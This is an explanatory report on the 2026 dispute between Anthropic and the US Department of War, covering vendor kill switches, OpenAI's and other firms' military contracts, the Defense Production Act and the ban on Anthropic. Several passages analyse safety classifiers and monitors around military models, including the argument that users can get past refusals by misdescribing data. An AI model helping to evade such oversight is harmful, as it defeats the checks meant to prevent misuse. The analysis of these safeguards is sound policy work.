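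Israel had protected itself better in its contracts with Amazon and Google. In 2021 the two companies signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services. According to leaked documents described in The Wire, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, and would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they did. Israel's Finance Ministry concluded that the government could use any service as long as the government did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. On this account, Nimbus combines something very like an any-lawful-use clause with a ban on cutting off the customer. Google responded that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract.

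### Comparing these cases with a model on government servers

| Case | Means of control | Notice | Effect on operations | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Not renewing a contract | Nine months | None known | Hire other companies |
| SpaceX, Crimea | Refusing to extend coverage | None that the crews knew of | Boats lost their link near the target | Appeal to Musk, or ask Washington to order it |
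| SpaceX, Kherson | Disabling terminals remotely | None reported | Communications blackout during an offensive | Very little at the time |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Disabling cloud accounts | Days, after weeks of publicity | None, according to Israeli officials | Move the data to another provider |
| A model on government servers | Trained refusals, and withholding new versions | Depends on testing and on the contract | Some tasks fail, and the model gradually becomes outdated | Keep using it while changing vendors |

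The Kherson and Unit 8200 cases are weak evidence of what Anthropic could have done to the Department, because SpaceX and Microsoft were running the equipment that their customers depended on, whereas Anthropic could not reach the copies of Claude on the Department's systems. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it similarly cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. An expert quoted in Fortune compared Microsoft's terms to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use its tanks. The comparison suits a copied model better than Azure, because a tank, like a copied model, keeps working after its manufacturer objects.

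Maven is a closer match because a vendor that falls out with the Department can decline further work, as Google did, while the Department keeps using the model it has and looks for another supplier. The main difference is that frontier models improve within months, so an old copy loses value quickly. If no other supplier's model were as good, the military could fall behind even if nobody switched off the model it had.

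In Musk and Isaacson's account of the Crimea episode, the boats reached a coverage limit that was in place before they set out, but their crews did not know about it. A trained refusal can surprise a user in the same way. The Department needs vendors to disclose the refusals they know about, just as Ukraine needed an accurate coverage map.

The Department's fear is much more justified when a vendor hosts the model itself, as Anthropic does for its commercial customers. If a cloud company runs the servers for the government, that company might be able to shut the model down even though the developer cannot. After Microsoft's decision, the Israel Democracy Institute warned that "servers may be local, but the kill switch sits abroad." The United States is in a stronger position than Israel or Ukraine because the largest cloud companies are American and subject to its laws. Berger (2025), in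 *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, suggests that Congress could consider giving the federal government a say when such companies cut off a security agency, but he warns against hasty restrictions.

A contract can protect the government against a vendor's sudden withdrawal without letting it use the model for every lawful purpose. The standard terms for commercial purchases already require a contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending. The Department could add a long notice period and financial penalties for an early cut-off, and still accept a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic offered something similar when it promised to keep Claude available during a change of vendor. A vendor that hosts its own model would lose the power that Microsoft used against Unit 8200. If the customer broke a usage limit, the vendor would have to keep the service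 running while it went to court.

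## The agreements OpenAI and other companies signed

OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had rejected, but it planned to run its own safety software around the model. Anthropic could not do this on the Department's systems. OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic. The agreement expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal and let the Department use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Most public information about the terms comes from OpenAI's statement *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published on 28 February and updated on 2 March.

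### What OpenAI published

The published clause allows the Department to use the AI system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI also announced three red lines, saying it would not allow its technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens in a "social credit" system. The first two closely match Anthropic's two limits.

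OpenAI also kept several practical safeguards. It has "full discretion" over its safety stack, including its filters, and can update it. The models stay in the cloud, so the Department does not get copies to install on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

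Employees and users criticised the deal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Department agrees that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI, the Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

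These terms were less settled than the announcement suggested, and OpenAI had said it was confident in its safeguards while it was still negotiating them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted reports on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. A day later Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

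### Whether the limits go beyond existing law

The weapons term is much narrower than OpenAI's red line. It bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so the term doesn't cover a weapon that lawfully chooses its own targets. Few statutes restrict what weapons the military can use, and none of them concerns AI. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, inrearkansas gives the ban on chemical and biological weapons as an example of such a statute.

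Two other terms also depend on existing rules. The system may not take over high-stakes decisions that those rules require a human to approve. The Department may use it for domestic law enforcement only as the law permits. The main law here is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally keeps the army out of civilian policing.

Repeating the law in a contract can still give the vendor a remedy, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University (Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, 2026). OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could call the violation a breach of its own agreement. The remedy would probably come late, however. Contract disputes take months or years, and terminating the contract does not undo what the government has already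 done, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The usual law on contract disputes also does not cover the 2025 prototype deals, because they were other transactions, so OpenAI's rights depend on whatever procedure it negotiated.

The original surveillance term also added little to existing law. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and similar authorities, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The March sentence on purchased data matters more. Agencies are largely free to buy such data, so a promise not to track Americans with it probably forbids something the law allows.

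Tillipman warns that the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", might mean it covers only surveillance that is already illegal. But that reading would leave the reference to purchased data with almost no purpose, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. Laperruque (2026) gives an example in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of anyone.

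Laperruque also notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting information, not searching information it already holds. The March text makes that meaning harder to rely on because it mentions the "use" of purchased data, but OpenAI has not published definitions of "tracking" or "monitoring". The exclusion of intelligence agencies clearly goes beyond existing law, but an agency might get around it by asking another part of the Department to run a task or by working in a joint task force.

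### If the law or a directive changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Department would have to follow those rules even if it later relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company meant the law in force when the contract was signed.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording of OpenAI's contract does not freeze the law. A contract that refers to "applicable law" normally means the law in force when the parties carry it out. The text mentions the January 2023 date of Directive 3000.09 when describing what the directive requires, but it contains no clear promise to keep following that version. Tillipman thinks the date offers limited support for OpenAI's reading, and that the unpublished text could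 settle the matter. Under the published wording, if Hegseth rewrote the directive to require less human control, the contract's weapons ban would become narrower too.

Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit promise to follow the old rules would bind the government. They rely on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress later abolished that treatment, and the Supreme Court confirmed that a contract does not take away the government's power to change the law.

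This part of the argument is weaker. A promise not to use OpenAI's model in a certain weapon would leave Congress free to allow the weapon and the Department free to build it with another model. In *Winstar* itself, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises even though the new law was valid. OpenAI could have had a more durable limit by banning the use regardless of what the law requires, as Anthropic did.

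### Amodei's criticism and OpenAI's answer

Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which he apparently wrote within hours of the announcement and which leaked on 4 March. He estimated that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military work. According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer, whether the people in a dataset are American, and how the government obtained the data. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that he soon apologised for the memo, but his technical argument does not depend on the memo's tone.

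OpenAI argues that it does not rely on the model alone to prevent prohibited uses. Its classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, can look for such uses, and its staff with security clearances could ask the questions that a model cannot answer for itself. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal rules out. It criticised other AI companies for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism fairly describes Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block requests.

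Amodei's objection is strongest for surveillance, because a classifier may not be able to tell where the data came from. Cleared staff would help if they could see how the Department used the answers and had the authority to object. The cloud-only rule is a better safeguard against putting a model inside a drone that has to work without a connection. It would not necessarily stop the Department from using a model in the cloud to choose targets and send them to a weapon.

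The role of OpenAI's staff remains unclear from the contract papers that the Department released after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the 27 February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to help military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. But the Department blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

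Another document defines the models OpenAI was to deliver as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was the Department's draft and that the Department agreed to remove the phrase (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Even by OpenAI's account, then, the Department had asked for a model that rarely refused. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Department says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI.

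The published terms also leave open what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful military request. The Department could cite "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its "full discretion". Tillipman notes that Hegseth's January memorandum, which called for models free from vendors' usage constraints, suggests how the Department would answer. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

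Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a vendor would disable a model during an operation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its safeguards, since a company that can update the filters on a running service could interrupt an operation.

### The other vendors

By May 2026 the Department had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks.

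| Company | Date | Published or reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Reported 23 February | Any lawful use; no text published |
| OpenAI | 27 February, revised in March | All lawful purposes, with the limits described above |
| Google | 27 April | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement about surveillance and weapons |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection | Announced 1 May | "Lawful operational use" |
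| Oracle | Announced 1 May, hours after the others | "Lawful use" |

The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which covers all eight companies, and Oracle (2026) used similar words. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as supplying models, and Amazon and Microsoft as supplying computing infrastructure. An infrastructure company gives up less by accepting a broad use clause if it has no model of its own in the deal.

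Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the two sides agreed Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google has no veto. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google can still decline particular projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

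None of the eight companies has published its full agreement. In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether the Department had offered any of them contract language it had refused to give Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it received. It was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so this is weak evidence that the two companies have no oversight terms.

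### Bargaining, engineering and pressure

There is good evidence of ordinary bargaining. xAI's deal was public before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on 24 February, and OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract on 6 February. The Department also made concessions. Amodei's memo claimed that, near the end of the talks, the Department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". A few days later, the Department accepted OpenAI's sentence on purchased data. On 4 March, after Anthropic's designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI official told staff Anthropic's talks had failed because Amodei had offended the Department's leaders.

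The timing also suggests that the companies were under pressure. OpenAI signed on the day the government punished its rival Anthropic, and Google and five other companies had signed by 1 May. Altman said he had been trying to "de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome". Warren's letter quotes a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Tillipman warned that companies afraid of a similar penalty would accept whatever terms the government demanded.

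No vendor has said that it signed out of fear. Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier. After the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI won its surveillance amendment while publicly opposing the designation. The threat probably made companies sign sooner, but the public evidence does not show that it made them give up limits they would otherwise have kept.

OpenAI's deal is the main evidence that a vendor can enforce its limits through engineering instead of contract terms. Google's reported promise to adjust its settings shows that such limits still depend on the contract, since a vendor can agree to switch them off. The Department can also try another model if OpenAI's software refuses a task. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

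The Department has continued to expand its use of OpenAI. On 31 August it added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In September its lawyers promised to release the correct version of the disputed OpenAI contract but gave no date. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But the reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, and by September the Department had reportedly almost finished moving its classified work to other models.

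## The threat to use the Defense Production Act

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. Google and the other vendors could all refuse the military's terms and give up the sale, but an order under the Act might take that choice away.

Press accounts differ on what Hegseth threatened. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he would force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a plan to use Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree, and AP gave a similar account. The difference matters because tailoring a model takes engineering work that supplying the existing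 model on new terms does not.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped it by 27 February. The administration imposed the ban and the supply chain designation instead. The government is not publicly known to have issued a Defense Production Act order to Anthropic since.

### How the Act works

Congress let four of the original Act's seven sets of powers expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three that remain, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and a power to collect information from industry. The government could use only Title I to make an unwilling vendor supply a model.

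The main provision of Title I is 50 U.S.C. § 4511, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* sets out. It gives the President two powers:

- **Priority.** The President may require companies to perform defence contracts before other work. To assure that priority, he may also require anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it.
- **Allocation.** The President may control who gets goods, services and the use of facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defence requires.

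Officials use the priority power by issuing rated orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rated order is a purchase order or contract that must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority regulations. A contractor that receives one must pass the rating on when it buys what it needs to fill the order. A rated order to a company whose platform includes Claude could therefore reach Anthropic indirectly.

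The Defense Department can place rated orders, but the Department of Commerce runs the rated-order system for most industrial products. Commerce can issue special directives that override the ratings and make a supplier accept an order, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001). Hegseth could have sent Anthropic a rated order himself, but he would have needed Commerce to override a valid refusal or to allocate Claude.

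The Act probably covers AI models. It defines "materials" to include products and technical information, and "services" to include work needed to develop or use a critical technology. The President decides which technologies are critical. These definitions seem broad enough to apply whether the Department receives a copy of the model or pays for access to it.

A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but its executives would take the threat of prison or an injunction seriously. If a company obeys, 50 U.S.C. § 4557 protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays.

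Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it more than 50 times and let it lapse in October and November 2025. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends the temporary provisions until 11 December 2026. The President signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A few provisions, including § 4557, do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

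### How Presidents have used it

During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. It has barely used that power since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government uses the priority power much more often, and regularly buys software and IT services with it.

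In the 1960s the government used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, made to a formula the military prescribed. The manufacturers later paid to settle lawsuits by veterans and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), reasoning that a law protecting companies from liability does not oblige the government to repay them. An AI vendor could likewise have to pay legal claims without reimbursement if it altered a model on government orders and the model then caused harm.

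In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, President Clinton ordered natural gas suppliers to keep selling to a utility that they feared could not pay. President George W. Bush briefly extended the order. The suppliers had to accept terms they would otherwise have refused, but they sold the same gas as before.

One use of the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic was closer to forcing a company to retrain a model. In 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which the company did not normally make. GM had already started preparing to build them with a ventilator manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused. Both the Trump and Biden administrations also used the Act to redirect medical supplies and prioritize vaccine contracts.

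President Biden used the Act in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, safety tests and who held the model weights. His Executive Order 14110, which Trump later rescinded, makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden relied on the power to collect information in Title VII, and a duty to report information is much lighter than a duty to supply a product. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans criticised even this use of the Act as overreach.

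The government has recently used the Act mostly to provide funding. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported grants under the Act, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. The President had found that natural gas capacity was critical to defence operations. After that finding, a court would be unlikely to hold that AI for the armed forces falls outside "national defense". But companies can turn down grants, so the energy projects are not precedents for compelling a company to act.

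### An order for the existing model

If the Department sent Anthropic a rated order for more use of Claude Gov on the terms in force in 2025, including both limits, that would be an ordinary use of the Act. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, advises contractors that they must accept a rated order if they normally sell the product and can meet the delivery terms. If Anthropic were short of computing power, it would have to serve the Department before its commercial customers, and it could not charge extra for doing so.

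Anthropic would lose little, since it was already willing to supply Claude on those terms. The same rule could matter more to a vendor that wanted to leave military work entirely. Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, but a company that sells a standard model to the public would find it hard to refuse a rated order for that model. The Department could also order each improved version when it went on sale, and the vendor would then lose much of the influence it gets from controlling updates.

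The Act gives the Department a weaker claim to unreleased models. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

### An order without the usage limits

Rozenshtein thinks the Department's most likely demand was for the same model without the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government would argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, since nothing in the model would change. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

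The regulations help the vendor. Under section 700.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided the supplier does not discriminate among customers. The government could reply that Anthropic's terms were not firmly established, because the company had already relaxed much of its usage policy for the Department. Anthropic could answer that it had kept these two bans throughout.

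The government's better reply is that the rule opens by allowing such refusals "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce could direct Anthropic to accept the order. The dispute would then be about whether the statute permits such a directive.

On a broad reading, the Defense Production Act lets the President make AI vendors give up usage limits. Congress wrote § 4511 in broad terms and left the President to judge what the national defence requires. Courts have sometimes read the Act broadly in wartime. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered airliners late because the Vietnam War had increased military demand. A federal appeals court held that the Act could protect the company even where officials had asked for priority without issuing formal orders.

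On the narrow reading, the priority power lets the government move ahead of other customers but not change the terms of the sale. The statute allows the government to make a company accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and Anthropic was not making the Department wait behind anyone. Section 4557 also forbids suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable orders. That rule protects equal treatment, but the Department wanted terms that no other customer had. The narrow reading fits the priority power better. Judges may defer to the President about what the military needs, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

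The allocation power gives the government a stronger argument because it expressly lets the President set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that language "arguably tilts in the government's direction". The eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* also requires a company to accept every allocation order, with limited exceptions.

But Commerce's rules make allocation a poor fit for this dispute. Section 700.30 reserves it for cases in which priority orders cannot secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy, and requires Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. Anthropic was offering the Department plenty of access to Claude, and they disagreed about how the Department could use it. The government could argue that unrestricted frontier models were scarce, which had some force in February, when Claude was deeply embedded in the Department's work,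 but much less by May, when eight companies had agreed to lawful military use of their technology.

Commerce could change its rules, and the statute is broadly worded. A court would then have to decide whether "conditions" means conditions on distributing a scarce product or any contract term the President wants. The first meaning suits a law written to ration metals, but a court might well accept the second during a serious war.

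Even if the government won, the model would keep its trained refusals.

### An order to retrain the model

The Department would need a third kind of order to remove the refusals too, one requiring Anthropic to train a new version of Claude. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) understood Hegseth's threat this way and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. The wording in Axios supports their interpretation, but the demands in the court record were about contract terms.

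The government would start with the statute's reference to anyone "capable" of performing a contract, since Anthropic is capable of retraining Claude. Its second textual argument would be that the statute defines services to include development work on critical technology. Baker says that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. That view is hard to reconcile with FEMA's advice to contractors, which limits the duty to accept contracts to things a business normally sells.

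The government's legal argument is also helped by Claude Gov, the versions of its model that Anthropic had already trained for national security customers. Anthropic said at launch that these models refused less often when handling classified material. Government lawyers could describe another adjustment as more of a service Anthropic already sells.

The government's case is harder because this adjustment would remove behaviour that Anthropic had deliberately kept. Section 700.13 lets suppliers refuse an order for "an item not supplied" or "a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to compel companies to make new products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Agent Orange is not a clear precedent because, although the military specified the mixture, its two herbicides were already commercial products.

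Rozenshtein adds two more reasons for doubt. The first is the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find very large powers in unclear statutes, although only part of the Supreme Court's majority relied on it in the 2026 tariff case. He also compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a firmer basis under the Defense Production Act than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. Even so, the Apple dispute shows that judges may resist ordering a company to work against its own product.

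An order to retrain a model would also face practical obstacles. The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government could bind Anthropic but could not stop its engineers from resigning. Officials would also have to specify what they were ordering, and if they asked for something as vague as "fewer refusals", the two sides could argue for months about whether the retrained model met the requirement. Under the current statute, an order to retrain would probably fail in court.

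### Objections about speech and compensation

Even if the Act authorised an order, Anthropic could argue that the order unconstitutionally compelled speech or took property without compensation. A successful speech claim could block the order, while a successful property claim would usually only require the government to pay.

The speech claim would be weak against the first two orders, which require no change to the model, but more serious against an order to retrain it. The government can normally specify the content of work it commissions, but here the company would not have agreed to do the work. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected. Anthropic could argue that its decisions about what Claude will and will not do are similarly expressive. The government would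 answer that a model used to identify targets is a tool, and that nobody outside the Department would take its answers for Anthropic's opinions. The claim is uncertain, but it gives judges another reason to interpret the Act narrowly.

A rated order comes with payment, so the first order raises no obvious problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation for taken property. The second might drive away Anthropic employees or customers who object to military use, but the Constitution does not usually require compensation for indirect losses. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War. A buyer lost a valuable contract for some of that steel and received no compensation.

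Anthropic would have a much better claim if the government demanded a copy of the weights and kept or shared it beyond what the contract allowed. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, but it also held that owners usually cannot stop a taking authorised by law if they can sue for compensation afterwards. Anthropic might therefore have to hand over the weights before a court decided how much it was owed.

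### The separate power to seize a plant

A different statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, does let the President take over a business that refuses a military order. It comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the laws whose procedures Truman did not follow in the steel seizure. The President must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery, then place an order and tell the company that the order falls under this law. The company must give the order the precedence he sets and fill it on time. If it does not, or will not produce the kind or quality ordered, the President may take immediate possession of its plant and run it.

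| | Defense Production Act, Title I | 50 U.S.C. § 3816 |
|---|---|---|
| What the President can order | Materials, services and facilities for the national defence | Articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear programme |
| Who must obey | Anyone the President finds capable | Anyone operating a plant, mine or other facility that can produce the goods |
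| If the company refuses | Prosecution or an injunction | Prosecution, or government possession of the facility |
| Maximum penalty | One year in prison and a $10,000 fine | Three years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Payment | The contract price | Fair and just compensation for the goods, and rent for a seized facility |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | None |

Section 3816 is stronger than Title I in one respect that matters for retraining, because it expressly covers a failure to produce the "kind or quality" of goods ordered. But it does not mention services, so the government would have to argue that a trained model is an "article" or "material". It would also have to argue that Congress had authorised the model's purchase exclusively for the armed forces. A commercial model sold to millions of people does not fit that description, but a special military version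 might if Congress had authorised its purchase.

Seizing a facility might also gain the government little. An AI company may rent its computing power from a cloud provider, in which case the data centre does not belong to the company. Soldiers could occupy the company's offices, but the government would still need people who knew how to train the model. The statute does not clearly say whether possession of a "facility" includes the weights stored there. A court would probably be sceptical if a President used a law about running factories only to copy the weights.

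### The threat as leverage and the renewal of the Act

Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Ignoring a formal order risks prosecution, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Weaker companies might give in before receiving an order. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which rejected the Department's terms two days after the meeting.

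The threat to use the Act lost credibility because Hegseth had combined it with the threat of a supply chain designation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential and the other treated its maker as a danger. The California judge later used the threat to invoke the Act as evidence that the designation was a pretext. The government's position is coherent if the danger was that Anthropic might stop supplying Claude, because an order under the Act would address that. It makes little sense if officials feared sabotage, the danger that the designation statute addresses, because the order would compel a suspected saboteur to build a military system.

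The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticised the threat, warning that it would show other companies what the government would do to get its way. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected that Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies". They said that using it this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress must vote regularly to keep the Act in force, and it could let the Act lapse if a Secretary overuses it.

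That consensus held in the House Financial Services Committee, which voted 41–0 in April for a bill to extend the Act until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would also limit the President's use of the priority power to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The new condition would not have protected Anthropic much, because the President can declare a national emergency himself. The bill does not address whether the government can order a product without its usage limits or make a company build a different one.

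## The President's ban on Anthropic and the California judgment

The administration first threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then tried to stop the government and its contractors from using it. It took three steps to do so between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and Anthropic challenged all of them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin decided the case on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but rejected the company's claim that the President had no power to issue his order.

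### The three acts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He said the government would "not do business with them again". He allowed agencies such as the Department six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

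A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post he gave a much broader order that, effective immediately, "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that order, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. Anthropic's court papers list Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, and both work for the military, so each would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

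The formal designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 came third. Hegseth signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation barred Anthropic from serving as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The bar had no end date, and Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the Department.

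| | President's order | Contractor boycott | Section 3252 designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Truth Social post, 27 February | Post on X, 27 February | Formal finding, 3 March |
| Who had to act | Every federal agency | Every company doing business with the military | The Department and its contractors on national security systems |
| What they had to stop | Using Anthropic's technology | All commercial dealings with Anthropic | Buying Anthropic's products for those systems |
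| Statute cited | None | None | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
| Result in August | Agencies may not carry it out | Set aside | Set aside |

Agencies began to obey the President within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

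### Why open usage limits are not a supply chain risk

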